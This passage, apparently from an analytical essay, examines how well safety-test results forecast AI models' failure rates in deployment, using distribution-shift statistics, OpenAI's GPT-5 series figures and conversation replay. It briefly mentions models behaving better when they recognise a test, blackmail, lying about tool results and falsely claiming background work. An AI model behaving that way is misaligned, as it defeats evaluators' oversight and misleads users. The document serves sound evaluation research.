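*Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2023) starts with the population of interest, which for a safety test would be real use, and divides it into many small, equally common regions. One region might be short medical questions that the model answers safely. Each region gets a random weight that makes it more or less common in the data than in the population. Because the regions are defined by outcomes as well as inputs, the weights can produce both covariate shift and conditional shift.

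The weights favour no region in advance, so averages stay unbiased. Over all the weights that could have occurred, the mean of a test's failure rate equals the rate in use. The variance of an average does change:

variance without a shift = Var / n

variance with a random shift = δ² × Var / n

Here Var is the variance of a single observation and n is the number of observations. Without a shift, δ² is 1.

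The formula assumes symmetry, meaning that if two events are equally common in the population, the shift typically changes their frequencies by the same amount. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that if the frequencies of very rare events also change very little, a single δ² applies to every average in the data, including the average prompt length and the failure rate.

A larger test does not remove the extra variance, because δ² grows with the size of the test:

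δ² = 1 + (n − 1) × δ_dist²

where δ_dist² is the strength of the shift itself. The variance is therefore about Var × (1/n + δ_dist²), and only the first term falls as n rises.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests in use and δ_dist² is 0.003. For a test of 1,000 prompts, δ² is about 4, so the standard error doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 prompts, sampling alone would give a standard error of 0.07 points, but the shift raises it to 1.2. A shift of this strength has the same effect as drawing every test prompt from only 333 situations picked at random from real use, so the developer would learn nothing about other situations by adding more prompts from those 333.

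### Why a drop appears only after selection

A random shift alone does not make safety gains fall on average. If a safety gain is the difference between two failure rates, it is also an average, so the gain on the test is an unbiased estimate of the gain in use. The gain in use is roughly as likely to be larger as smaller, and the shift only widens the error bars. Multiplying the gain by a shrinkage factor below 1 would make the forecast too low on average.

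That changes when a developer picks the method with the best result. In the earlier example, the true effects of the methods had a standard deviation of 4 points, the noise had one of 3, and an observed lead of 10 points implied an expected true lead of 6.4. If δ² is 4, the variance of the noise is 36 instead of 9:

expected lead in use = 10 × 16 / (16 + 36) = 3.1 points

The shift changes the 95% interval from [1.7, 11.1] points to [−3.4, 9.6], so the apparent winner could plausibly be worse in use than the average method. The winner tends to be a method that does well in situations the test happens to over-represent.

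Testing the winner again on fresh prompts from the same source corrects for the ordinary winner's curse, but it misses most of this loss. Sampling contributes 9 of the noise variance of 36, and the shift contributes the other 27. Fresh prompts bring new sampling error but the same shift, so on average the winner's lead would fall from 10 points to 8.3 in the second test, and to 3.1 in use. Even if a test were large enough to eliminate sampling error, an observed lead of 10 points would imply a lead of only 3.7 in use.

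### Estimating the strength of the shift

A developer has to estimate δ² from data, for example by comparing several estimates of the same quantity. Suppose five test sets are used to measure the same failure rate, each with a sampling error of 0.7 points. If the five results have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, their variance is four times what sampling alone would produce, so the estimate of δ² is 4.

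Jeong and Rothenhäusler apply this idea to several analyses of one dataset, such as regressions that adjust for different variables. In their simulations with eight regressions, intervals widened by the estimated δ contained the true value much more often than ordinary intervals.

The estimates must all be of the same quantity. A jailbreak benchmark and a power-seeking benchmark measure different things, so treating them as estimates of one quantity would make δ² too large. The estimates should also have different sources of error, because five near-copies of one benchmark will give similar results whether or not they resemble real use. Even with five suitable test sets, the estimate of δ² is imprecise. In the example, its 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 33.

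Researchers who combine studies in a meta-analysis also find that effects often differ between settings. They therefore distinguish a confidence interval for the average effect from a prediction interval for the effect in the next setting. For example, a developer might measure the same safety gain precisely in six settings and find that the failure rate falls by a factor of 2.7 on average (a log gain of 1.0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log gains. The confidence interval for the average would run from a 1.6-fold to a 4.6-fold improvement. The prediction interval for a seventh setting would run from about a 1.5-fold worsening to an 11-fold improvement. Measuring more settings would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would always include the spread between settings.

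The usual meta-analysis estimates that spread directly from outcomes in several settings. In the random shift model, the spread is a multiple of the ordinary sampling variance, so an analyst can estimate it from a single dataset if the symmetry assumption holds. Jeong and Rothenhäusler would use a meta-analytic model when the analyst knows enough to describe how the errors of the estimates are related, and their random shift model otherwise.

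Both approaches have trouble with errors that all the settings share. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, warn that a meta-analysis of several environments cannot support conclusions beyond those environments. If all six settings in the example are tests with unusually hard prompts, their spread contains no information about the effect of easier prompts.

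A developer can also estimate the shift by comparing test prompts directly with real ones, which requires no record of failures. Since the same δ_dist² applies to every average, the developer can measure it on characteristics recorded for both, such as prompt length, language and topic. Suppose there are 10,000 test prompts and 10,000 real ones, and each characteristic is scaled to have a variance of 1. Sampling alone would make the squared difference between the two averages about 0.0002. If the squared differences average 0.0032 over many characteristics, subtracting 0.0002 gives an estimate of 0.003 for δ_dist². The developer could then use this estimate to widen the error bars on the failure rate before release.

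### Evidence from repeated experiments

This second method works only if visible changes help predict invisible ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with their 680 psychology studies of 25 hypotheses. Adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics had left the prediction intervals too narrow. On a standardized scale, however, the shift in outcomes among people with similar recorded characteristics was often no larger than the shift in those characteristics.

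The random shift model would explain both findings. If a single δ_dist² sets the size of every shift, characteristics and outcomes move by similar amounts on a standardized scale. Reweighting can remove only the part of the shift that acts through the recorded characteristics. If those explain 10% of the variation in outcomes, perfect reweighting removes 10% of the variance due to the shift, which reduces the corresponding standard deviation by only about 5%. The welfare trials, where reweighting also made little difference, fit this pattern, although a systematic difference in how the sites ran their programmes could have had the same effect.

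Replication studies suit the model because the teams follow a common protocol, so most of the remaining differences are accidental, and nobody gains from pushing the results in one direction. Jin and colleagues limit their argument to settings without an adversary, and they give a change in how participants are recruited as a counter-example. The replication studies show that random shift occurs, but under conditions that a product launch rarely meets.

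### Combining random and systematic shift

Many real changes are partly systematic. A hospital may specialize in older patients and also differ from other hospitals in many accidental ways. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, model such a change as a systematic shift in the mix of a few recorded characteristics, followed by a random perturbation of the whole distribution.

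Reweighting corrects the systematic part of the change, but reweighting on every characteristic also adjusts for random fluctuations, which makes the estimate noisier without correcting the outcomes. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore reweight only on characteristics that appear to have shifted systematically. For the random part, they combine information from the two populations and widen the intervals.

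They tried the method on three datasets by predicting results at one site from another:

- In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories repeated tests of 10 hypotheses at sites where the organizers expected the original findings to hold. A version that treats the whole shift as random had up to 40% less error than a standard reweighting method on one hypothesis.
- In a second project, researchers had deliberately chosen 13 panels of participants that differed from one another. The new intervals contained the actual result at least as often as intended on every panel.
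- For incomes in American states, the intervals were much better than those from reweighting alone, but they were still too narrow for several states, including California and New York.

Jin and Rothenhäusler treat the states as a stress test. They suggest that the shifts relevant to income may have been larger than those in the recorded characteristics, which would violate the assumption of a single δ_dist². In such cases, they propose increasing δ_dist² for the outcome. A forecaster without outcomes from real use would have to guess the size of the increase.

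A related method could help a developer who has several test sets. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, give each dataset a single weight, chosen so that the weighted averages of many characteristics match those of the target population. They predicted incomes in other states from Californian data, then added data from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different. As the Puerto Rican share grew, error rose for methods that weighted everyone equally or weighted each person separately, but stayed low with one weight per dataset. For predictions about Washington state, the method gave Puerto Rico a weight near zero.

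A developer could give more weight to the test sets that best match live traffic on topic, language and length. This would not help if every set differed from traffic in the same way, because the weighted average would differ in that way too.

### Changes that push in one direction

Changes in the failure rate partly cancel when their directions are random, so they usually add up to less than changes that all go the same way. Suppose 100 differences between testing and deployment each move the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it, independently of the others, the total change has a standard deviation of 1 point. If all of them raise it, the total change is 10 points.

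The change from safety tests to ordinary use can't be treated as random, because developers deliberately make the tests harder than ordinary traffic. GPT-5.2's failure rate for violence was about 800 times as high on OpenAI's hard prompts as in use. Under the random shift model, the average test rate over all possible shifts equals the rate in use. Because a failure rate can't be negative, the probability that it is at least 800 times its average is at most 1 in 800, however strong the shift. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the gap, which exists because OpenAI chose hard prompts.

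The two-step model does not fix the comparison. Its systematic step reweights recorded inputs, but a test built from earlier models' failures is missing many ordinary requests, and reweighting cannot add them.

A defender of the analogy could reply that a forecaster should apply the model to gains. If hard prompts multiply every model's failure rate by the same factor, the factor cancels in the log gain, and only the leftover variation has to be random. This is a better argument, but several common changes would push the leftover variation in one direction as well:

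- New tools open up new ways to cause harm. A model that can send emails can do damage that a model limited to conversation cannot, and this affects many kinds of request at once.
- New users can differ from existing ones in a consistent way. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer whose model for predicting which customers would leave became much less accurate for customers gained through a marketing campaign.
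- Attackers look for requests that make a model fail and then repeat them. A region that was almost absent from traffic can become common because it contains failures, which violates both the symmetry assumption and the condition that rare events change only slightly.
- A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test makes the measured failure rate too low, and a larger test will not average this out.

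Some of these changes also continue from one release to the next. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) used a random shift model to predict outcomes for asylum seekers as conditions changed over time. The paper describes a setting with no adversarial agents and assumes that shifts have no momentum, so the change in one period does not help to predict the next. Recorded variables, such as the date, have to capture any steady trend. If companies give models more autonomy with every release, the shifts have momentum, and a forecaster who treats each shift as independent will repeatedly err in the same direction.

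### Changes that might pass, and how to check

Treating the change as random is more plausible when both samples come from ordinary traffic. A developer might build a test from a random sample of last spring's conversations and want to forecast the failure rate this autumn. Some of the differences would come from the season, the mix of topics and the wording of requests.

Changes in season, topic and wording each have a predictable part that belongs in the systematic step. Homework questions return every September, so the developer can adjust for the calendar and treat the remaining differences between years as random. News events may raise or lower interest in a topic with no lasting pattern, but a steady rise in requests for code is a trend. Ordinary variation in wording may also have no direction, but when a phrase gets around a model's refusals, people copy it for that reason.

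*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) shows how to check whether a shift looks random. Using five years of daily sales of 50 items at 10 stores, the researchers compared the averages at one store with those at each of the others. They transformed the variables to remove correlations and divided each difference by its sampling error. With no shift, the results would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A random shift should leave them roughly normal but more spread out, which is what the researchers found.

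A developer could do the same with 50 characteristics of the spring and autumn conversations. If the change is random, only two or three of the 50 standardized differences should lie beyond ±2 after allowing for the estimated δ_dist². A diagnostic by Jin and Rothenhäusler would flag any beyond about ±3.3 as a sign of systematic shift. The developer should also repeat the comparison over several periods, because a characteristic that keeps moving in the same direction is shifting systematically even if no single change is large enough to be flagged.

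Even if these checks pass, the failure rate could shift more than the recorded characteristics, as incomes may have between states. The developer would need graded conversations from several past periods to see whether changes in the failure rate were as large as δ_dist² implies.

The shift would also have to be extremely weak for a forecast of rare failures to be useful. Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns in use. With a δ_dist² of 0.003, the random shift alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 55 per 100,000, more than five times the rate itself. Reducing that to 1 per 100,000 would require a δ_dist² of one millionth. The test would then have to represent real use as accurately as a random sample of a million situations would.

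## Forecasting from earlier models' test and deployment results

Developers who have already released several models can forecast a new model's failure rate in deployment without describing the shift from testing. They fit a line to the earlier models' failure rates in testing and deployment, then use it to predict the new model's deployment rate from its test result. The shift can be large and systematic, like the one from hard prompts to ordinary traffic, as long as it affects the new model much as it affected the old ones.

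### Rebuilt image tests

The best-known evidence that such lines exist comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two tests that researchers had used for almost ten years. They took images from the same sources as the original tests and checked the labels the same way. Models were still less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

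The drop was very regular, however. The models kept almost the same ranking, and on ImageNet their scores followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Anyone who knew this line could have forecast that a model with 80% accuracy on the old test would get about 69% on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

The slopes above 1 mean that the later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if years of reusing the old tests had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three ImageNet tests from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how consistently human annotators had matched each photograph to its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the test with the most consistent matches and 11.8 points lower on the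 test meant to be closest to the original.

The slope for accuracy can be above 1 while the retained share is below 1. On CIFAR-10, an older method called random features had an error rate of 14.4% on the old images and 26.9% on the new ones. The best neural network had error rates of 1.6% and 4.5%. Its error rate was therefore nine times lower on the old images but only six times lower on the new ones, which gives a retained share of 0.81. On ImageNet, the retained share between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best model is 0.75.

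In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to regression to the mean. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones using about ten annotators per image. Engstrom and colleagues used 40, who accepted the label 80.7% of the time for the new images and 85.2% for the originals. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. The line was useful for forecasting even before anyone knew this, because the harder images affected all the models similarly.

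Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the points fall on a line. Each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of a test's images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in the form of a normal curve, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reversing Φ puts accuracies on what statisticians call the probit scale, where the scores on any two tests lie on a straight line with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1). Making every image harder lowers the line without tilting it. The slope falls below 1 if difficulty varies more on the second test. For example, it is 0.63 if σ rises from 1 to 2.

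### When the line holds and when it breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. On the probit scale, a straight line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on several related tests explained over 99% of the variation. The figure was 98% for satellite photographs from later years and 88% for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data usually moved it along the same line.

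The linear relationship was much weaker in other cases. In one dataset of tissue slides, classifiers that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding a simple kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced the share of variation the line explained to 44%.

Miller and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the relationship is nearly a straight line when the data shift in a random direction that is independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, the proof does not apply and the relationship can be far from straight. This matters for Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI chose with knowledge of its earlier models.

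The relationship can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to the tissue slides and trained many classifiers on top of each of ten networks. Among classifiers on the same network, higher accuracy at familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy at the new one. Four of five other datasets showed the same pattern to some extent. This can happen when a model relies on a clue, such as an image's background, that is informative in one dataset and misleading in the other. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because their models were too similar.

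In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) added wrong labels to satellite images that also contained a misleading regional clue. Among models that had memorized the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data, whereas with correct labels the two rose together. In their simulations, when some labels were wrong, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

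A line fitted to past models' test and deployment results depends on how the developer made those models. If the next model scores better because of a narrow fix, like Anthropic's first attempt to train away blackmail, its deployment results may be far from what the line predicts.

### Evidence from language models

Rebuilt tests for language models have also mostly preserved rankings. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used newly written questions to check scores on a popular arithmetic test. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions. Models that were more likely to generate the original questions tended to lose more, but the leading models showed little or no overfitting. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and found that rankings stayed largely the same,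 although scores on the original wording may overstate what models can do.

Averages are easier to predict than individual results. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions on seven subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave both versions to several language models. The models' average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation for single subjects was 0.38. Forecasts for separate kinds of misbehaviour may likewise be less accurate than forecasts of an average across them.

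Success on one unfamiliar test is also a poor predictor of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tracked their accuracy on seven unfamiliar test sets during training. After removing the part of each score that accuracy on the familiar test could predict, they found no consistent relationship between scores on the unfamiliar sets. Scores on two sets could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained on at most 128 examples, so larger models may behave differently.

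All of these studies compare one test with another. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared test scores with real work, measured by how often developers accepted code changes into a project within a week. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 4.3. Across five other upgrades, the rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 0.2.

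That result is weak evidence that benchmark gains disappear in use. Developers were already accepting about 95% of changes, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% of those accepted had been accepted by their own authors. Developers could also complete harder work with a better model without raising the acceptance rate. For safety, success in use has to be measured by something that can still change.

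### Failure rates for four OpenAI models

Williams and colleagues provide a better source of safety data, listing failure rates on Challenging Prompts and in ChatGPT traffic for nine categories of disallowed content. Each sequence in the table gives results for the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in that order.

| Category | Failures on the test (%) | Failures in use (per 100,000 turns) |
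|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 → 29.4 → 19.0 → 21.0 | 32.0 → 70.4 → 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.7 → 15.9 → 2.1 → 5.7 | 11.4 → 38.0 → 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violence | 9.1 → 14.5 → 9.1 → 16.9 | 7.7 → 11.3 → 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8 → 4.1 → 2.1 → 2.9 | 35.2 → 19.7 → 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 → 16.3 → 7.7 → 0.0 | 31.0 → 23.6 → 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 5.4 → 6.6 → 3.9 → 6.7 | 69.4 → 53.0 → 88.7 → 110.2 |
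| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 → 8.7 → 0.9 → 3.4 | 2.4 → 9.4 → 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 → 7.2 → 4.7 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 5.5 → 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 2.0 → 0.8 → 4.6 |

The test is a poor predictor even of the direction of change. Williams and colleagues report that it correctly predicted whether the rate in use would rise or fall in 16 of the 27 cases, and in seven of the 13 cases where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

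Large changes on the test were also much smaller in deployment. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, test failures fell in all eight categories with non-zero scores, by a geometric mean of 61%. In deployment, the geometric mean across the same eight categories fell by only 14%.

To turn this pattern into a forecast, let x be the logarithm of the change in a category's test rate (new rate ÷ old rate) and y the logarithm of the change in its rate in use. The best-fitting line through the origin has the slope

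slope = Σxy / Σx²

The line goes through the origin so that a case with no change on the test is forecast to have no change in use. The slope is then an average of the retained shares, weighted toward cases with larger changes on the test. It is 0.33 across 23 cases, excluding four with a zero score because zero has no logarithm. This slope is a new calculation from the published figures and does not appear in the paper by Williams and colleagues.

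At that slope, halving the failure rate on the test would reduce the rate in use by about 20%. The estimate is rough. The three model changes give separate slopes of 0.49, 0.21 and 0.38, and treating these as independent measurements gives a 95% interval for their average of about 0 to 0.7. Sexual content involving minors has more than half the weight in the estimate because its test rate changed so much, and without it the slope is 0.28.

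Individual categories also lie far from the line, which explains only about a third of the squared log changes seen in deployment. Given this scatter, the 95% prediction interval for a single category would extend a factor of about 2.6 above and below the forecast.

### Forecasting GPT-5.4 from the earlier models

A slope fitted to all the data cannot show whether the method would have worked in advance. For a fairer check, a forecaster can fit the slope to the first two model changes only, which gives 0.31, and then forecast GPT-5.4:

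forecast rate = GPT-5.2's rate in use × (GPT-5.4's test rate ÷ GPT-5.2's test rate)^0.31

The table compares these forecasts with the actual rates. It also includes the forecasts from OpenAI's own method, which fits a separate line for each category.

| Category | No change | Pooled slope | OpenAI's separate fits | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 24.3 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
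| Violence | 11.4 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 27.5 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 104.9 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing (test score of zero) | 13.2 | about 4 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism (test score of zero) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Using the pooled slope to shrink the change on the test gives forecasts that are off by a factor of 1.22 on average (geometric mean) across the seven categories with non-zero scores. The average is 1.45 for forecasts that assume no change from GPT-5.2, and 1.66 for forecasts that assume the whole change on the test carries over to deployment.

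The method would have failed the same check one release earlier. Forecasting GPT-5.2's eight rates with the slope from the first model change alone, 0.49, gives an average error of 1.45, compared with 1.40 from assuming no change. The method has therefore succeeded in one of two attempts, the one for GPT-5.4, and anyone who proposes it now already knows both results.

Leaving out the zero scores also makes the method look more accurate than it is. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a more than fivefold rise in the failure rate in deployment. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test rate fell from 7.7% to zero, while the actual rate in deployment was 11.4 per 100,000. With Jeffreys smoothing, the pooled forecast is 5.5 per 100,000 if the test has 100 prompts and 2.8 if it has 1,000. OpenAI's forecast of 0.7 implies a test of roughly 300 prompts, which would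 make the pooled forecast about 4.

With these two categories included, the pooled slope's average error rises to 1.6, barely better than the 1.65 from assuming no change. Depending on the size of the test, the pooled slope could do slightly worse than that assumption.

Zero scores are likely to become more common as models improve, so the method fails in the categories where developers have apparently made the most progress. A forecaster who sees a zero before release can assume no change for that category. This would have reduced the average error across all nine categories to 1.44, although this rule too was chosen with hindsight.

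### Why so little of the change carries over

Noise in the test scores is one reason for the low slope, though how much it explains depends on the size of the tests. Random errors make some test changes look larger than they are without a matching change in use, which flattens the line. The measured slope equals the noise-free slope multiplied by the share of the squared test changes that is real. If each category had 300 prompts and the errors were independent, that share would be about 84%, and removing the noise would raise the slope only from 0.33 to 0.39. With 100 prompts per category, it would rise to 0.63.

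Regression to the mean is another possible reason, since it makes a new model look safer on prompts chosen for earlier models' failures. But it cannot explain the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, when test failures rose in all eight categories with non-zero scores. The geometric mean failure rate rose by 86% on the test and 38% in use, so the deterioration, like the gains, was smaller in use than on the test.

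If a test covers only some of the ways a model fails, failure rates in use would change less than test rates, whether they rise or fall. Suppose 40% of the failures in use are of the kind the test measures, and the other 60% stay the same from one model to the next. If the tested kind becomes twice as common, failures in use rise by 40%, a retained share of 0.49. If it becomes half as common, they fall by 20%, a retained share of 0.32. The real figures have the same asymmetry, with a slope of 0.49 when test rates rose and 0.21 when they fell, but two releases are too few to establish that partial coverage is the cause.

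The slope is less likely to be low simply because test prompts are harder than ordinary requests. Suppose real requests are easier than test prompts but vary in difficulty by the same amount. Under Recht and colleagues' difficulty model, if the failure rate on the test fell from 10% to 5%, a rate in use of 50 per 100,000 would fall to about 13. Rare failures would drop by a larger factor than common ones, which is the opposite of what happened. The model can produce a low slope only if real requests vary much more in difficulty than test prompts. That is plausible, since ordinary traffic includes both requests for recipes and detailed requests for help with crimes.

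Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates and found that they typically varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. New system prompts and other adjustments may have caused some of that variation. Such changes scatter the points around the line, but they change its slope only if they happen to correlate with the test scores. With three model changes, such a correlation could easily occur by chance.

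### One slope or a separate line for each category

OpenAI's method fits a line of the form

log(rate in use) = α × log(test rate) + β

with its own α and β for each category. In principle this is more realistic, since a test may track real use better for hate than for violence. But Williams and colleagues had only GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to fit each line to. With two coefficients and three observations, the formula for least squares gives an expected squared error on new outcomes that is five times the error on the data used for fitting.

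The fitted exponents look much like noise. Recalculated from the published rates, α ranges from about −0.95 for sexual content to 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing. An exponent of −0.95 means that doubling the failure rate on the test would roughly halve the rate in deployment. When GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the sexual-content test, the fit therefore forecast that the deployment rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 failures per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

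For non-violent wrongdoing, the exponent looked reasonable, but the test score of zero put the forecast far outside the range of the earlier data. The fit predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times the forecast. Extremism is a stranger case because all three earlier test scores were zero. If every test had the same number of prompts, the smoothed scores would be identical and there would be no slope to estimate. The natural forecast would then be the average of the earlier rates, about 0.5. OpenAI's forecast of 0.1 presumably reflects small differences in the number of prompts, not any change in the models.

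Across the seven categories with non-zero scores, the separate fits have an average error of 1.55, compared with 1.22 for the pooled slope. Across all nine categories, the separate fits' average error is about 3. Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in these fits after seeing the actual rates, which improved the forecasts.

Besides having only one number to estimate, the pooled slope has the advantage of adjusting the latest rate in use, while a separate fit can leave out how common the failure was last month. A compromise would start from the latest rate but shrink each category's exponent towards the pooled one, as Morris's methods shrink noisy results towards their group average. With three models, the forecasts would stay very close to the pooled ones. The exponents could differ more between categories as OpenAI releases more models, if it keeps the test and its grading the same.

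### OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations

Few published pairs of test and deployment results exist for other developers or releases, but OpenAI gave partial figures for an October 2025 update meant to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* specifies that this reduction was in production traffic.

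For the matching tests, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide, so failure rates fell from 73% to 8% and from 23% to 9%. Since failures in actual use fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, the retained share is about 0.5 to 0.7 for psychosis and 1.1 to 1.7 for suicide.

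The pooled slope of 0.33 would have forecast that undesired responses in use would fall by about 51% for psychosis and 26% for suicide, which is too pessimistic for both. One possible reason is that OpenAI aimed this update at the same problems in testing and in use, whereas the GPT-5 releases changed many things at once. The high shares are more surprising because OpenAI chose these test prompts, too, for their high likelihood of producing undesired responses, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

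These results suggest that the slope varies more between updates than the GPT-5 series alone indicates. If the slopes for the three model changes in that series were random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth would run from about −0.4 to 1.1. The shares for psychosis fall inside that interval, and those for suicide are at its upper end or beyond.

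## Forecasting by replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on ordinary use instead of converting test results into failure rates in deployment. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, which takes people's conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off just before a reply, and has the new model write that reply. The failure rate among the new replies is the forecast, so the developer doesn't need to fit a line.

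### How the method works

Williams and colleagues follow five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and write grading instructions for any that turn up.
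4. Freeze the grading instructions, grade the replies and record the failure rate for each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

They tried this on the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of their 1.3 million conversations date from one to three weeks after GPT-5.4's release. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and the other nine include inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned and falsely claiming to be working in the background.

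The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI excluded business customers, users who had opted out, its own employees, file attachments, its coding agent Codex, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. If people prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive requests, the sample will contain too few such requests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Nine kinds of disallowed content also appear in Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 changes from one model to the next. In 13 of these, the rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Part of this gap comes from extremism, where every model scored zero on the test, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the test in seven. For the 14 smaller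 changes, replay was right eight times and the test nine times.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, and across 60 forecasts the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 90 times as often as it gave unsafe replies about self-harm, and any forecast that gets such large differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

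As planned, Williams and colleagues formally compared replay with the simple no-change forecast, scoring each by the probability it assigned to the number of failures later seen. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test found no evidence of an overall advantage. Average error (geometric mean), a simpler measure recalculated from the published rates, was almost the same for both, at 1.75 for replay and 1.80 for no change.

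A few common behaviours largely determined the formal score. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 turns, close to replay's forecast of 198. For invented facts, replay forecast 127 but the actual rate was 322, so GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a much better guess.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed more. It had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But this comparison favours replay, because a no-change forecast must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in categories chosen for changing that much. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

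### Forecasts revised after release

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, meaning they filed their forecasts and scoring rules in advance. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replays more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day.

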